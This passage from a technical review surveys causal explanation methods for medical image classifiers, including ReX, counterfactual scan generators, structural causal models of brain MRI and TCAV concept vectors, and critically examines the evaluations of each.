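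Responsibility also ignores changes in probability that don't flip the model's answer. If the model reports disease above 50%, a lesion whose removal lowers the probability from 99% to 51% isn't decisive on its own. The measure needs no access to the model's internals, but *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) points out that it doesn't explain a classifier's behaviour globally. A lesion's responsibility in one patient doesn't show how the model treats other patients.

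### ReX on flat images

Finding the exact responsibility of every pixel would take far too many model runs, so a tool called ReX approximates it. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) treats each pixel as either visible or masked and records whether the model's answer stays the same. It assumes that pixels do not causally affect one another. This is reasonable for an image file because masking one pixel leaves the others unchanged, even though neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

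ReX produces a responsibility map and a small set of pixels that is enough for the model to give its original answer when everything else is masked. On photographs, these sets covered 3% to 5% of the image on average. They are not guaranteed to be the smallest possible.

A sufficient set can leave out a lot of evidence. In the three-lesion example, one lesion is sufficient, so the explanation could omit the other two. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) adds two other kinds of explanation to ReX. A necessary explanation is a set whose removal changes the answer, and a complete explanation is both sufficient and necessary. In the example, both would contain all three lesions.

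*MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) compared ReX with four other methods on 1,252 2D slices of brain MRI that contained a tumour. It measured overlap with a radiologist's outline by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. ReX scored 0.42, Grad-CAM 0.33 and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, 0.27. LIME, which fits a simple model to masked copies of the image, scored 0.16, and RISE, which masks the image at random, scored 0.10. The random masks covered only about a tenth of each slice, so the model still reported a tumour in 77% of the masked copies, which gave RISE little information about which areas mattered.

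The comparison is somewhat biased towards ReX because ReX's developers ran it, used default settings for nearly everything, and turned the other methods' heat maps into outlines with a rule similar to the one ReX uses. The score also measures localisation, not faithfulness.

### 3D-ReX, step by step

Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *3D ReX*, extended the tool to volumes. It works as follows:

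1. The model classifies the original scan, and the software creates an empty map of the same size.
2. The software picks two of the three axes at random and cuts the scan at a random position along each, which makes four boxes.
3. It masks different combinations of boxes and runs the model on each altered scan.
4. When the answer stays the same, the boxes that contributed to it receive responsibility. The software discards boxes that never contribute.
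5. It cuts the remaining boxes into smaller ones and repeats the test until they are too small or the limit on model runs is reached.
6. It starts again with different random cuts, so that responsibility builds up where the evidence is.
7. It can then use the map to extract a small set of voxels that is enough for the original answer.

Cutting along all three axes would be more thorough, but it would make eight boxes instead of four, raising the number of possible combinations of masked and visible boxes from 16 to 256. The difference grows with every round. If a disease affects the whole brain, every altered scan might keep the original answer and need further division. Two rounds could then take 256 runs with four boxes and more than 65,000 with eight. Kelly and colleagues' upper limit on ReX's computation for flat images also grows in proportion to the number of pixels. A cube of 96 voxels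 per side has 13.5 times as many voxels as a 256 × 256 slice has pixels. Navaratnarajah and colleagues call the amount of computation a significant limitation, although they don't report running times.

The values on the map also depend on where the cuts fall. If two of the three lesions are in one box and the third is in another, hiding one box is enough to make the other decisive, so each box has a responsibility of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Repeating the search with different cuts evens out these differences, but the ranking of voxels is more meaningful than their values.

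### Two fillers, two explanations

To test 3D-ReX, Navaratnarajah and colleagues trained a 3D network on MRI scans of 655 stroke patients and 581 healthy people. The network was 97% accurate on 124 scans it had not seen. Stroke is a good test case because the damage is often localised and experts can outline it.

The masked boxes were filled in three ways. Filling them with the average brightness of the stroke scans produced no usable explanation. Filling them with zeros produced explanations that overlapped closely with the stroke. Filling them with patches from a healthy person's scan also produced explanations, but these highlighted a part of the brain away from the stroke.

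The zero filler is less realistic than the healthy patches, even though its explanations look right. The researchers describe zero as outside the normal range and unlikely to match any part of a brain. They suggest that the healthy patches may have revealed a more complex set of regions that the model relied on, and they want to confirm this with a larger model and dataset.

The network could also have learned a shortcut. The stroke scans came from one public collection and the healthy scans from another, so it could have told them apart by differences in contrast or noise. The researchers aligned all the scans to one template, but that would not remove such differences. A healthy patch probably came from the second collection, so pasting it in would replace signs of the first collection as well as signs of stroke. Undamaged tissue from other stroke patients would be a better filler, because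 it would replace the lesion with tissue from the same collection.

The evidence for 3D-ReX is preliminary. The paper shows detailed results for one patient, in whom the explanation lay perpendicular to the outlined lesion. The researchers say they "do not claim a comprehensive evaluation" and leave numerical tests on a large dataset for later. Some of them published further results with ReX in September 2026, but only on 2D images.

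Chockler and Halpern discuss a stricter definition of actual causation that would avoid the problem with fillers. It rules out "unreasonable" changes, so that a cause can't depend on a situation that could never occur, such as a brain with a rectangular block of zeros. Under this definition, researchers would have to replace the lesion with something a patient could actually have.

### Why a counterfactual scan has to look real

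A counterfactual scan does this by redrawing part of the scan instead of masking it. The usual aim is to find the most similar realistic scan that gets a different answer:

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = c' \;\text{ and }\; x' \in \mathcal{R}$$

Here $x$ is the original scan, $d$ measures how different two scans are, $f$ is the model, $c'$ is the other answer, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of realistic scans.

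Without the last condition, the search usually finds invisible noise. If $G_i$ is the gradient of the score at voxel $i$ and $\delta_i$ is a small change there, the score changes by about $\sum_i G_i \delta_i$. Each contribution may be tiny, but the search can choose the direction of every change so that they all shift the score the same way. Take a CT cube of 128 voxels per side, with an average gradient magnitude of 0.000005 per Hounsfield unit. Changing each of its 2.1 million voxels by one unit, which nobody could see, would shift the score by about 10, enough to raise a predicted probability from under 1% to over 99%. The resulting scan shows that the model is fragile, but not which features of the disease it uses.

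No one can specify exactly which scans are realistic, so researchers use a generative model, a network trained to produce images like those in a dataset. They edit the short numerical code that the model turns into an image, rather than editing voxels directly. The model has learned to produce vertebrae and lungs rather than finely tuned noise, so it cannot produce most adversarial patterns.

### Diffusion autoencoders

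In *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator without labels on 2D images, including 12,019 CT slices of the spine. The generator compresses each image into 512 numbers and a noise pattern that holds the fine detail, and can redraw the image from both. The team then trained a linear classifier to detect fractured vertebrae from the 512 numbers alone.

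A linear classifier separates healthy from fractured with a flat boundary, so a counterfactual takes only a little geometry. If $w$ is the image's code, $n$ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary and $b$ is a constant, then:

$$\text{dist}(w) = \frac{n \cdot w + b}{\lVert n \rVert}, \qquad w' = w - 2\,\text{dist}(w)\,\frac{n}{\lVert n \rVert}$$

This reflects the code across the boundary. If a fractured vertebra's code lies 3 units from the boundary, its counterfactual lies 3 units away on the healthy side. The code therefore moves 6 units, which makes the change easier to see, although just over 3 would have changed the answer.

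A generator must also redraw an image without losing the disease, or the loss will look like part of the explanation. StyleGAN2, an older type of generator, mostly erased the fracture even when Atad and colleagues asked for no change. The diffusion autoencoder's copies were much closer to the originals, scoring 0.040 on a measure of perceived difference, compared with 0.098 for StyleGAN2. The classifier's AUC for fractures was 0.96, close to the 0.98 of a network trained in the ordinary way. For swelling around brain tumours, its AUC was only 0.57 to 0.63, so a counterfactual for that task would mostly explain a classifier that does little better than chance.

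A clinician who reviewed examples of the altered scans found several faults. One spinal disc that was supposed to show the most severe grade of degeneration looked like grade II. Some retinal images became blurrier as they were altered to look healthier. The swelling in one brain only partly disappeared, and some brains changed size.

In the strangest result, a piece of lung appeared beside the vertebrae when the researchers altered them further in the healthy direction. Fractures are less common higher up the spine, where the vertebrae lie next to the lungs, so "healthier" had partly come to mean "higher up". In another example, the vertebra in the centre stayed the same while the one above it changed.

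Atad and colleagues interpret the lung as a bias in their model, which is plausible because their classifier uses the same code that the generator draws from. With a separate classifier, the lung might only reflect what the generator had learned. The method is designed to avoid an external classifier, so it explains a new model built on the generator rather than one a hospital already uses.

### COGENT: editing the building blocks of a CT volume

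Rząsa, Zabdyr and colleagues (2026), in *COGENT*, produced counterfactual scans for true 3D data. They worked with Sybil, the model that predicts lung cancer risk from a chest CT. COGENT first represents the scan as a large number of 3D Gaussians, soft ellipsoids that each have a position, size, orientation, opacity and brightness. Software draws CT slices from these and passes them to Sybil. Every step is differentiable, so the gradient of Sybil's score shows how to adjust each Gaussian:

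$$\theta_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\theta_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a property of a Gaussian, $\alpha$ is the step size and $L$ is the gap between Sybil's score and the desired one. In another version, $L$ rewards a higher risk score. $\Pi$ keeps each property within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its starting value. After ten steps, Sybil's predicted probability changed by about 4 percentage points on average with the tightest limit and 48 with the loosest. The Gaussians that changed the most form the explanation.

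When Rząsa and colleagues edited the scan directly, they got scattered speckles. Editing the Gaussians gave compact changes that looked more like anatomy. They also compared COGENT with saliency methods:

| Method | Localisation | Perturbation score | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGENT | 0.284 | 0.040 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.026 | 0.66 |
| Plain gradients | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.025 | 0.038 | 0.67 |
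| Input × gradient | 0.022 | 0.040 | 0.63 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.029 | 0.21 |

COGENT's large lead in localisation is misleading because the software selects the Gaussians inside the tumour's outline before the search starts, and only those can change. The saliency methods had to find the tumour in the whole scan. A fair comparison would either let COGENT edit the whole lung or discard everything outside the outline for every method. On the perturbation score, which doesn't depend on the outline in this way, COGENT is level with a very simple method, multiplying the input by its gradient.

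Rząsa and colleagues wanted to know whether the regions that drive Sybil's prediction coincide with the tumour. But their search could change only the tumour, so it could not show whether Sybil used something else.

A radiologist then judged that the edits weakened signs of malignancy in 40% of cases, left them about the same in 40% and strengthened them in 20%. The paper presents these ratings as support for the method but doesn't give the number of cases. If the edits were meant to lower Sybil's risk score, however, 60% of them failed to make the tumour look less malignant. COGENT's search procedure is also a standard way to create adversarial noise. Applying it to Gaussians makes the changes smoother, but it may still find changes that affect Sybil without meaning anything to a doctor.

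### Removing and inserting whole nodules

*Auditing Sybil* gives stronger evidence about the same model because its edits have a clear meaning. The researchers trained a generator to fill in a missing part of a chest CT from its surroundings. Because nodules take up so little of the lungs, the generator nearly always fills the gap with healthy tissue. For a patient with five nodules, the software makes all 32 combinations of present and removed nodules, runs Sybil on each, and divides the score among the nodules, their interactions and the rest of the scan.

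Two radiologists looked at 40 small cubes of tissue, half of them real and half with a nodule removed. They classified 57% correctly, which is not statistically better than guessing. But the test was so small that, if both judged every cube, a true accuracy of 65% would also fit the result. To check for side effects, the researchers also replaced random parts of the lung, which hardly changed Sybil's score. Repeating the nodule removal with different random starting points gave nearly the same results, while plain masking gave unstable ones.

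In most patients, adding up the separate effects of the nodules reproduced Sybil's score almost perfectly. But the fit is perfect by construction when a patient has only one nodule, so the result would be more convincing if it were reported only for patients with three or more.

The audit found serious faults in individual cases. In one patient with cancer, Sybil correctly predicted a high risk, but the nodules contributed almost nothing overall and the score came from the rest of the scan. In a patient without cancer, half of the predicted risk came from two ECG electrodes on the skin. The researchers found the electrodes by replacing regions that Sybil's attention map highlighted and checking whether the score changed. This is a good use for a saliency map because the map only has to suggest where to look. COGENT could not have found the electrodes because they were outside the tumour.

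They also inserted each of 20 nodules at about 900 positions in each of 12 patients' scans, producing around 200,000 scans. Sybil's score rose more when a nodule was in the upper part of the lungs, which agrees with established clinical risk models. It tended to rise less when a malignant nodule was near the edge of the lung, where the most common type of lung cancer usually starts, but distance from the edge alone explained only 7% of the variation. An observational study could not have moved a nodule to different positions within the same patient.

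### Counterfactuals without a generator

Kelly and colleagues object to using generators at all, because doing so explains one black box with another. If the classifier labels a generated scan differently, the change might reflect the classifier, how the generator represents a normal image, or a quirk of the search. They instead take material from images the classifier has already labelled as diseased.

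To explain why a brain slice got the answer "no tumour", the software finds the most similar slice that got the answer "tumour" and uses ReX to find the pixels responsible for that answer. It then places a small rectangle on the first slice and gradually shifts the brightness inside it towards the values of those pixels. If the answer doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle. A clinician can also choose where the rectangle goes, for example to test a particular structure.

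The tests used 560 2D MRI slices and 277 skin photographs. The better version changed the answer for 85% of the MRI slices and 67% of the photographs while staying within a set distance of the original. A diffusion model also changed the answers, but its images were much further from the originals. A generative adversarial network, an older kind of generator, turned every image into nearly the same picture, which reliably changed the answer but revealed very little about any individual patient.

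The comparison favoured images that stayed close to the original, and an image changed only within a small rectangle almost always does. It did not measure realism, so a bright patch that changes the classifier's output from "no tumour" to "tumour" does not show how the classifier would respond to a real tumour in the same place. The researchers have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful, and they have not applied the method to volumes.

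Realistic edits are less likely than crude ones to confuse the model, but they often change several things at once, which makes their effects harder to trace. Researchers could reduce this problem by undoing the changes piece by piece. If a generator removes a fracture and adds a lung, they can make one image with the fracture restored and the added lung kept, and another with the lung removed and the fracture still missing, then run the classifier on both. This applies the three-lesion test to the differences between two scans. If restoring the original lung region never affects the answer, whatever else is restored, the explanation should leave that change out.

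### A cause of the score is not a cause of the disease

Even a perfect edit would only show what caused the model's output. Moving the same nodule from the lower to the upper lung raises Sybil's predicted risk, so the nodule's position affects the score. This does not show that a patient's nodule would become more dangerous if it were higher up. Upper-lung nodules are more often malignant, but smoking or another factor could explain both where they grow and how they behave. Researchers need a structural causal model of the disease to tell these possibilities apart.

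## Simulating a patient's scan with a causal model of disease

To estimate what a patient's scan would have looked like without the disease, researchers give each variable in a structural causal model an equation in terms of its direct causes. The variables can include age, sex, diagnosis, the volume of an organ and the image itself:

$$x_k = f_k(\text{pa}_k, u_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the variable, $\text{pa}_k$ are its direct causes and $u_k$ stands for everything else that affects it. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives a causal graph.

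Researchers choose a change, such as removing a diagnosis, and the equations determine what else changes with it. This calculation involves no classifier, unlike the searches for counterfactual scans in the previous section.

### Three steps for one patient

Suppose the volume of the hippocampus, in millilitres, follows this invented equation:

$$V = 5.0 - 0.02 \times \text{age} - 0.6 \times \text{disease} + U$$

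Disease is 1 for a person with Alzheimer's disease and 0 for everyone else. A 75-year-old patient has the disease and a hippocampus of 2.7 ml. Calculating the volume without the disease takes three steps:

1. **Abduction** infers the patient's unexplained variation. The equation predicts 5.0 − 1.5 − 0.6 = 2.9 ml, and the measured volume is 0.2 ml lower, so $U = -0.2$.
2. **Action** sets the variable of interest. Disease becomes 0, while age and $U$ stay the same.
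3. **Prediction** recomputes everything downstream, which gives 5.0 − 1.5 − 0.2 = 3.3 ml.

In this example, the average healthy 75-year-old has a hippocampus of 3.5 ml. The patient's result is lower because $U$ carries over the factors other than age and disease that made this hippocampus small.

Changes pass only from causes to effects. If researchers set the volume to 3.3 ml directly, the diagnosis would stay the same, because hippocampal volume does not cause the disease in this model. The new image would have a larger hippocampus but keep the other signs of Alzheimer's.

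### From handwritten digits to brain slices

Abduction is a simple subtraction for a volume but much harder for an image. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, used neural networks for it. An encoder compresses the image into a short code $z$, and a decoder redraws the image from the code and the patient's other variables. In their experiments, the counterfactual image was:

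$$\tilde{x} = x + \big[\mu(z, \widetilde{\text{pa}}) - \mu(z, \text{pa})\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the image the decoder generates, $\text{pa}$ are the patient's real values and $\widetilde{\text{pa}}$ are the new ones. The decoder generates one image from each set of values, and the method adds the difference between the two images to the real one. Fine detail that the decoder can't reproduce, such as the exact folds of the cortex, therefore stays in the result.

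The model used only one 2D slice, at 64 × 64 pixels, from the middle of each of 13,750 brain MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. In the causal graph, brain volume depends on age and sex, and ventricle volume depends on age and brain volume. Raising a person's age made the brain smaller and the ventricles slightly larger. Reducing brain volume directly made the ventricles smaller instead, because larger brains tend to have larger ventricles.

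To measure errors against known counterfactuals, Pawlowski and colleagues generated images from handwritten digits with a program that made thicker strokes brighter. They then used three models to thicken the strokes. The model with the complete graph had an average error of 17.6. A model without the arrow from thickness to brightness had an error of 31.8, because it thickened the strokes without brightening them. A third model, in which neither property affected the image, left the digits unchanged and had an error of 41.6. With real patients, nobody would have the correct image for comparison, so this test could not show that an arrow was missing.

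*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues, 2023) produced sharper images of 192 × 192 pixels, again from flat brain slices and also from chest X-rays. The researchers used a hierarchical autoencoder, which stores information about the image at several levels of detail. They found that a decoder can ignore the changed variable and return almost the same picture. To prevent this, they trained the decoder further with a second set of networks that predicted the variable's new value from the new image.

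This extra training made the simulated changes much easier for a network to recognise. For disease status on the X-rays, the AUC rose from about 0.72 to 0.98. For age, the error in the predicted age fell from about 10 years to 6.6. These results may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the training optimises the images against the same kind of network that is later used to evaluate them.

### Whole brains in a compressed space

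A brain scan of 144 × 176 × 144 voxels has about 3.6 million values. In *Latent Causal Modeling for 3D Brain MRI Counterfactuals*, Peng, Xia and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder to compress each scan and applied the causal model to the compressed code rather than directly to the voxels. Their causal graph contains age, a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder, and the volumes of the frontal lobe, the parietal lobe and the insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain.

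The calculation is the hippocampus example repeated for every number in the code. If $Z$ holds the codes of all the patients, $P$ their ages, diagnoses and volumes, and $B$ the fitted effects, then:

$$U = Z - PB, \qquad \tilde{Z} = U + \tilde{P}B$$

The decoder then turns the new code $\tilde{Z}$ into a full volume. Changing age visibly altered the ventricles, while changing the diagnosis had subtle effects across the brain.

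Peng and colleagues compared 24 regional volumes in 400 synthetic brains and 400 real ones using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread. It was below 0.2, which counts as a small difference, in 12 regions and below 0.4 in 21. This shows that the synthetic brains are realistic as a group, but not that any one of them is the right counterfactual, since a generator could get the same result by producing realistic brains that don't match the patients they are meant to simulate.

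### Volume scores, altered masks and guided diffusion

Alcohol use disorder thins parts of the cortex by amounts too small to see, and a generator trained to make the whole image look right can easily lose them. Li, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model*, therefore controlled the anatomy voxel by voxel:

1. Software outlines the brain regions on the patient's MRI and measures their volumes.
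2. A structural causal model links age, sex and diagnosis to the volumes of five cortical regions. After a change of diagnosis, it gives each region a new volume while keeping the patient's unexplained variation.
3. The software alters each region's mask, the set of voxels that belong to it, to match the new volume.
4. A diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step, partly converts the original scan into noise. It then rebuilds the scan using the new masks and diagnosis.

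The third step applies the anatomical rule that when the cortex shrinks, the fluid outside it fills the space and the white matter underneath stays where it is. If a region shrinks from 60,000 voxels to 58,500, the software therefore reassigns 1,500 voxels to fluid, choosing the boundary voxels that already looked most like fluid. Shrinking the mask evenly from all sides would be simpler but would also move the boundary with the white matter.

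Three experts, each with over 20 years of experience, tried to tell 50 synthetic scans from 50 real ones and were right 46% of the time, no better than guessing. However, these synthetic scans came from the image generator alone, without a patient, a graph or masks, so the result is only weak evidence about the counterfactuals.

A second scan of the same person some years later can approximately check a simulated change of age, as Pawlowski and colleagues had suggested. Li and colleagues tried this on 71 people with repeated scans, using a version of their model without the masks. They simulated each person's first scan at the ages of the later visits and compared the ventricle volumes with those in the real follow-up scans. The average correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.38 and 0.31 for two other generators. Forty-one of these people had only two scans, and a correlation between two points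 is always 1 or −1, so the size of the error is a better measure. The error was also significantly lower than for the other generators.

The disease test used scans of 222 people with alcohol use disorder and 199 healthy people. In the real scans, the two groups differed significantly in five cortical regions but not in the occipital lobe. The full model reproduced this pattern, including when healthy people's real scans were compared with simulated scans of the same people as if they had the disorder. Without the masks, none of the five differences was significant in that comparison.

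This is good evidence that the masks transfer small volume changes to the image, but much weaker evidence about what alcohol does to the brain. The causal model learned the volume differences from other people in the same study, the masks imposed them on the image, and the researchers then measured them again. If something other than alcohol caused the original differences, the simulated scans would still have reproduced them.

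### Six generators compared

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation*, compared six generators on the same task. They trained them on MRI scans from ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease, with participants aged 55 to 96. The graph has arrows from the volumes of seven brain regions to the image, but contains neither age nor diagnosis. The tests were:

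- **Composition:** redraw the scan without changing anything and compare it with the original.
- **Reversibility:** change a volume, change it back and compare.
- **Realism:** compare the features of generated and real scans.
- **Effectiveness:** change one volume and measure how far the result is from the target.
- **Minimality:** check that the other volumes stayed the same.
- **Generalisability:** repeat the effectiveness test on people aged 12 to 28 from another study.

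In the table, higher similarity is better, up to a maximum of 1, and lower is better in the other columns. The volume errors are averages over the seven regions, with each region's volume scaled from −1 to 1.

| Generator | Similarity after 10 redraws | Realism score | Volume error, ADNI | Volume error, young people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic autoencoder | 0.68 | 9.1 | 0.028 | 0.144 |
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.064 | 0.059 |
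| Autoencoder with linear model | 0.63 | 0.3 | 0.061 | 0.053 |
| Basic adversarial network | 0.06 | 70.9 | 0.086 | 0.082 |
| Fine-tuned adversarial network | 0.04 | 51.9 | 0.116 | 0.124 |
| Hierarchical adversarial network | 0.55 | 8.1 | 0.054 | 0.136 |

The basic autoencoder reached the target volumes most accurately, but its brain images were blurry. The hierarchical autoencoder, which follows the same idea as the 2023 model, preserved the scan almost perfectly. But a program that simply returned the original scan would also score perfectly on composition, reversibility and realism. Only the volume error would show that it had changed nothing, so that column deserves the most weight.

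On ADNI, five of the six generators were least accurate when editing the ventricles. In young people, the ventricle error rose to 0.49 with the basic autoencoder and 0.44 with the hierarchical adversarial network, perhaps because their ventricles are much smaller than those of the older adults in the training data.

All six generators did badly on minimality. In four of the seven regions, editing a different region consistently caused an unintended change larger than the error from editing the region itself. For example, shrinking the parietal lobe also enlarged the frontal lobe, and editing the insula shrank the cortex next to it.

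Sun and colleagues suggest that current causal models don't capture how brain structures depend on one another. Their own causal graph has no arrows between regions, so changing one region should leave the others unchanged. But the skull holds a limited volume, so if the frontal lobe grows, something else has to take up less space. Some of the failures in which a generator also changes neighbouring regions may therefore come from the graph and not from the generator. A better test would start with a list of which neighbouring changes are anatomically necessary.

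### Auditing a classifier with simulated patients

*Auditing Sybil* inserted and removed nodules, which works for a finding that occupies one place. Age affects the whole brain at once, so an auditor who wants to know whether an Alzheimer's classifier mistakes normal ageing for disease needs a causal model to simulate it. Take a healthy 60-year-old with a hippocampus of 3.8 ml, so that $U = 0$ in the earlier equation. The classifier's scores here are invented:

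| Simulated scan | Hippocampus | Predicted probability of Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawn with no change | 3.8 ml | 12% |
| Age 80, still healthy | 3.4 ml | 45% |
| Age 80, hippocampus held at 3.8 ml | 3.8 ml | 17% |
| Age 60, with the disease | 3.2 ml | 70% |

The redrawn scan is the control. If the real scan scored 10%, redrawing alone added 2 points, so the auditor should compare the other results with the redrawn scan's 12%. Twenty years of healthy ageing raise the score by 33 points, which would cause many false alarms in older patients. When the simulation keeps the hippocampus the same size, ageing adds only 5 points, so the classifier mostly reacts to shrinkage that both ageing and Alzheimer's cause.

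The graph affects how the auditor sets up the test. In the chest X-ray model of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, age is a cause of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), so raising a patient's age can also add the disease. To study age alone, the auditor also has to fix whether the patient has the disease.

There is little evidence on how well such audits work for medical volumes. *Causal Generative Explainers using Counterfactual Inference* (2024) notes that Pawlowski and colleagues did not try their models on image classifiers, and demonstrates the idea on handwritten digits. The three whole-brain studies above tested the generated scans but did not use them to audit a disease classifier.

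An audit could also wrongly attribute a flaw in the generator to the classifier. Li and colleagues trained their ageing model on two studies, one of teenagers and young adults and one of people around 60 and older. Because age differs with the study and its scanners, the model could make a scan look older partly by making it look like a scan from the second study. If a classifier's score rises on the aged scans, it might be responding to the scanner. Adding the source of each scan to the causal graph, which Pawlowski and colleagues suggest for a related purpose, could reduce the problem if the age ranges of the studies overlapped.

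### What the data cannot confirm

All of these methods assume that the graph is correct and that no unmeasured variable affects both a cause and its effect. The hippocampus example shows what happens when the second assumption fails. Suppose disease of the small blood vessels shrinks the hippocampus by 0.5 ml and also raises the risk of Alzheimer's, so that 60% of Alzheimer's patients have it but only 20% of healthy people. If Alzheimer's itself removes just 0.4 ml, the average difference between the groups is still:

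$$0.4 + 0.5 \times (0.6 - 0.2) = 0.6$$

A model that omits the vessel disease would fit the group averages perfectly and attribute all 0.6 ml to Alzheimer's. It would calculate that the 75-year-old patient would have had 3.3 ml without Alzheimer's, when the correct answer is 3.1 ml. More scans would make the 0.6 ml estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

The alcohol study may have this problem. Li and colleagues set out to replicate findings from a 2018 study by Sullivan and colleagues, whose title also lists drug dependence and hepatitis C as factors in the cortical damage. The graph used by Li and colleagues includes neither factor, so a scan simulated "with alcohol use disorder" may include some effects of other drugs or hepatitis C.

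Even a correct graph with no hidden variables may not determine the counterfactual. Suppose the disease shrinks naturally large hippocampi the most, so that $U$ is added to the volume in healthy people and subtracted in patients. The patient's 2.7 ml then gives $U = +0.2$, and the volume without the disease would be 3.7 ml instead of 3.3 ml. If each value of $U$ is as likely as its negative, this equation and the original predict the same volumes in both groups, so even a randomised experiment could not tell them apart. The reversal is medically far-fetched, but it shows that the counterfactual depends partly on the form of the equation.

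Researchers can't check a simulated scan of the patient without the disease against a real one, because the real one doesn't exist. A scan from before the diagnosis comes closest, but the patient was younger then, and Alzheimer's damages the brain for years before doctors detect it. Researchers can, however, report how much the simulated scan changes when they add a plausible hidden cause or redraw an arrow in the causal graph. If the simulated hippocampus stays between 3.1 and 3.3 ml under every reasonable graph, the result is still useful.

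### CausalX-Net and the word "causal"

A paper that calls its method causal should specify a causal graph and test interventions on it, but the word doesn't guarantee that it does either. For example, the image encoder in Li and colleagues' system is "causal" only in the sense common in video software, where each frame depends on earlier frames but not later ones.

*CausalX-Net* (Prakash, Rao and colleagues, 2025) does both. Its network outlines brain tumours on 3D MRI, using four types of scan per patient. The graph has links from the scan types to the network's internal features, and from both to each voxel's label. It also includes expected links, such as one from the contrast-enhanced scan to the "enhancing" part of the tumour, which brightens when it takes up the contrast agent. The main intervention is to set one type of scan to zero and record how the labels change.

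The graph therefore describes how the network uses its inputs. In the patient, the causal direction is reversed, because the tumour causes the bright area on the scan. The graph's direction suits the labels, which experts draw from the images, but it can't support conclusions about the tumour's biology. Removing the contrast-enhanced scan made the enhancing region disappear in 25 of 30 cases, and Prakash and colleagues concluded that the region's voxels probably contain living tumour. The test shows only that the network needed that scan to find the region, which is unsurprising because the region is defined by its appearance on that scan.

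Several of the results are hard to reconcile:

- Without the contrast-enhanced scan, the overlap with the expert outline of the enhancing tumour fell only from 87.9% to 82.6%. A region that disappears in 25 of 30 cases should have an overlap of zero in those cases. The two tests may use different branches of the network.
- The overall score of 87.9% is higher than the score for any of the four tumour sizes, which run from 77.8% to 86.0%. That is impossible if they describe the same scans.
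- One of the two external test sets, ISLES 2017, contains stroke scans, which have no enhancing tumour to outline.

The paper also reports that three neuroradiologists drew more accurate tumour borders with its causal maps and rated them well above Grad-CAM. Given these inconsistencies, that finding needs independent confirmation. Removing one type of scan at a time is still a worthwhile test, because hospitals often have incomplete sets of scans and need to know which types the network needs.

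## Finding concepts inside a trained network

A heat map over a lung nodule doesn't show whether the model reacted to the nodule's spiky edge or to its brightness. To find out, researchers can examine the network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. If spiky and smooth nodules produce reliably different activations, the network distinguishes between them, and a further test can show whether this distinction affects the diagnosis. These methods work on a trained model without retraining it.

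### Concept vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. To find out whether a lung cancer model responds to spiculation, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Collect scans that show spiculated nodules and scans that don't.
2. Run the network on both groups and record the activations of one layer.
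3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the spiculated scans.
4. For each scan of a patient with cancer, calculate whether a small step along this direction would raise the cancer score.
5. Report the share of scans for which it would.

If $a$ stands for the layer's activations, $v$ for the concept vector with its length set to 1, and $S_c$ for the score for class $c$, the last two steps are:

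$$D_c(x) = \nabla_a S_c(x) \cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{scans of class } c \text{ with } D_c(x) > 0}{\text{all scans of class } c}$$

Suppose the layer has only two activations and the vector for spiculation is (0.6, 0.8). The first scan below has a gradient of (2, 1), so $D_c$ is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The last column repeats the calculation for a random direction.

| Scan | Gradient of the cancer score | Along spiculation (0.6, 0.8) | Along a random direction (0.8, −0.6) |
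|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | (3, 0) | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Four of the five values are positive in both columns, so spiculation and the random direction both score 0.8. Reversing the random direction would turn its 0.8 into 0.2. Random directions therefore average 0.5, but any one of them can score far from 0.5, so a single high score means little.

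Kim and colleagues deal with this by refitting the concept vector many times, typically 500, with different random counterexamples, and testing whether the average score differs from 0.5. With that many runs, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. An average of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1 is about 4.5 standard errors from 0.5, so researchers should report the score alongside the test result. The choice of layer also matters, because if only one linear layer follows the chosen one, the gradient is the same for every scan and every direction scores either 0 or 1.

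TCAV lets the user define a concept after training, sometimes with as few as 30 pictures. But the concept vector captures whatever those pictures have in common, which may not match the label. When Kim and colleagues used a vector for "CEO" to rank pictures of stripes, pinstripes came first. Similarly, if most of the example scans of spiculated nodules came from one hospital, the vector could partly represent that hospital's scanner. Kim and colleagues tested the method on 2D images, mostly photographs, though researchers have also applied concept vectors to heart scans.

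### Measured quantities and radiomics

Some concepts are measurements, such as the diameter of a nodule, and splitting them into "present" and "absent" wastes information. Researchers can replace the linear classifier with a linear regression that predicts the measurement $q$ from the activations:

$$q \approx v \cdot a + b$$

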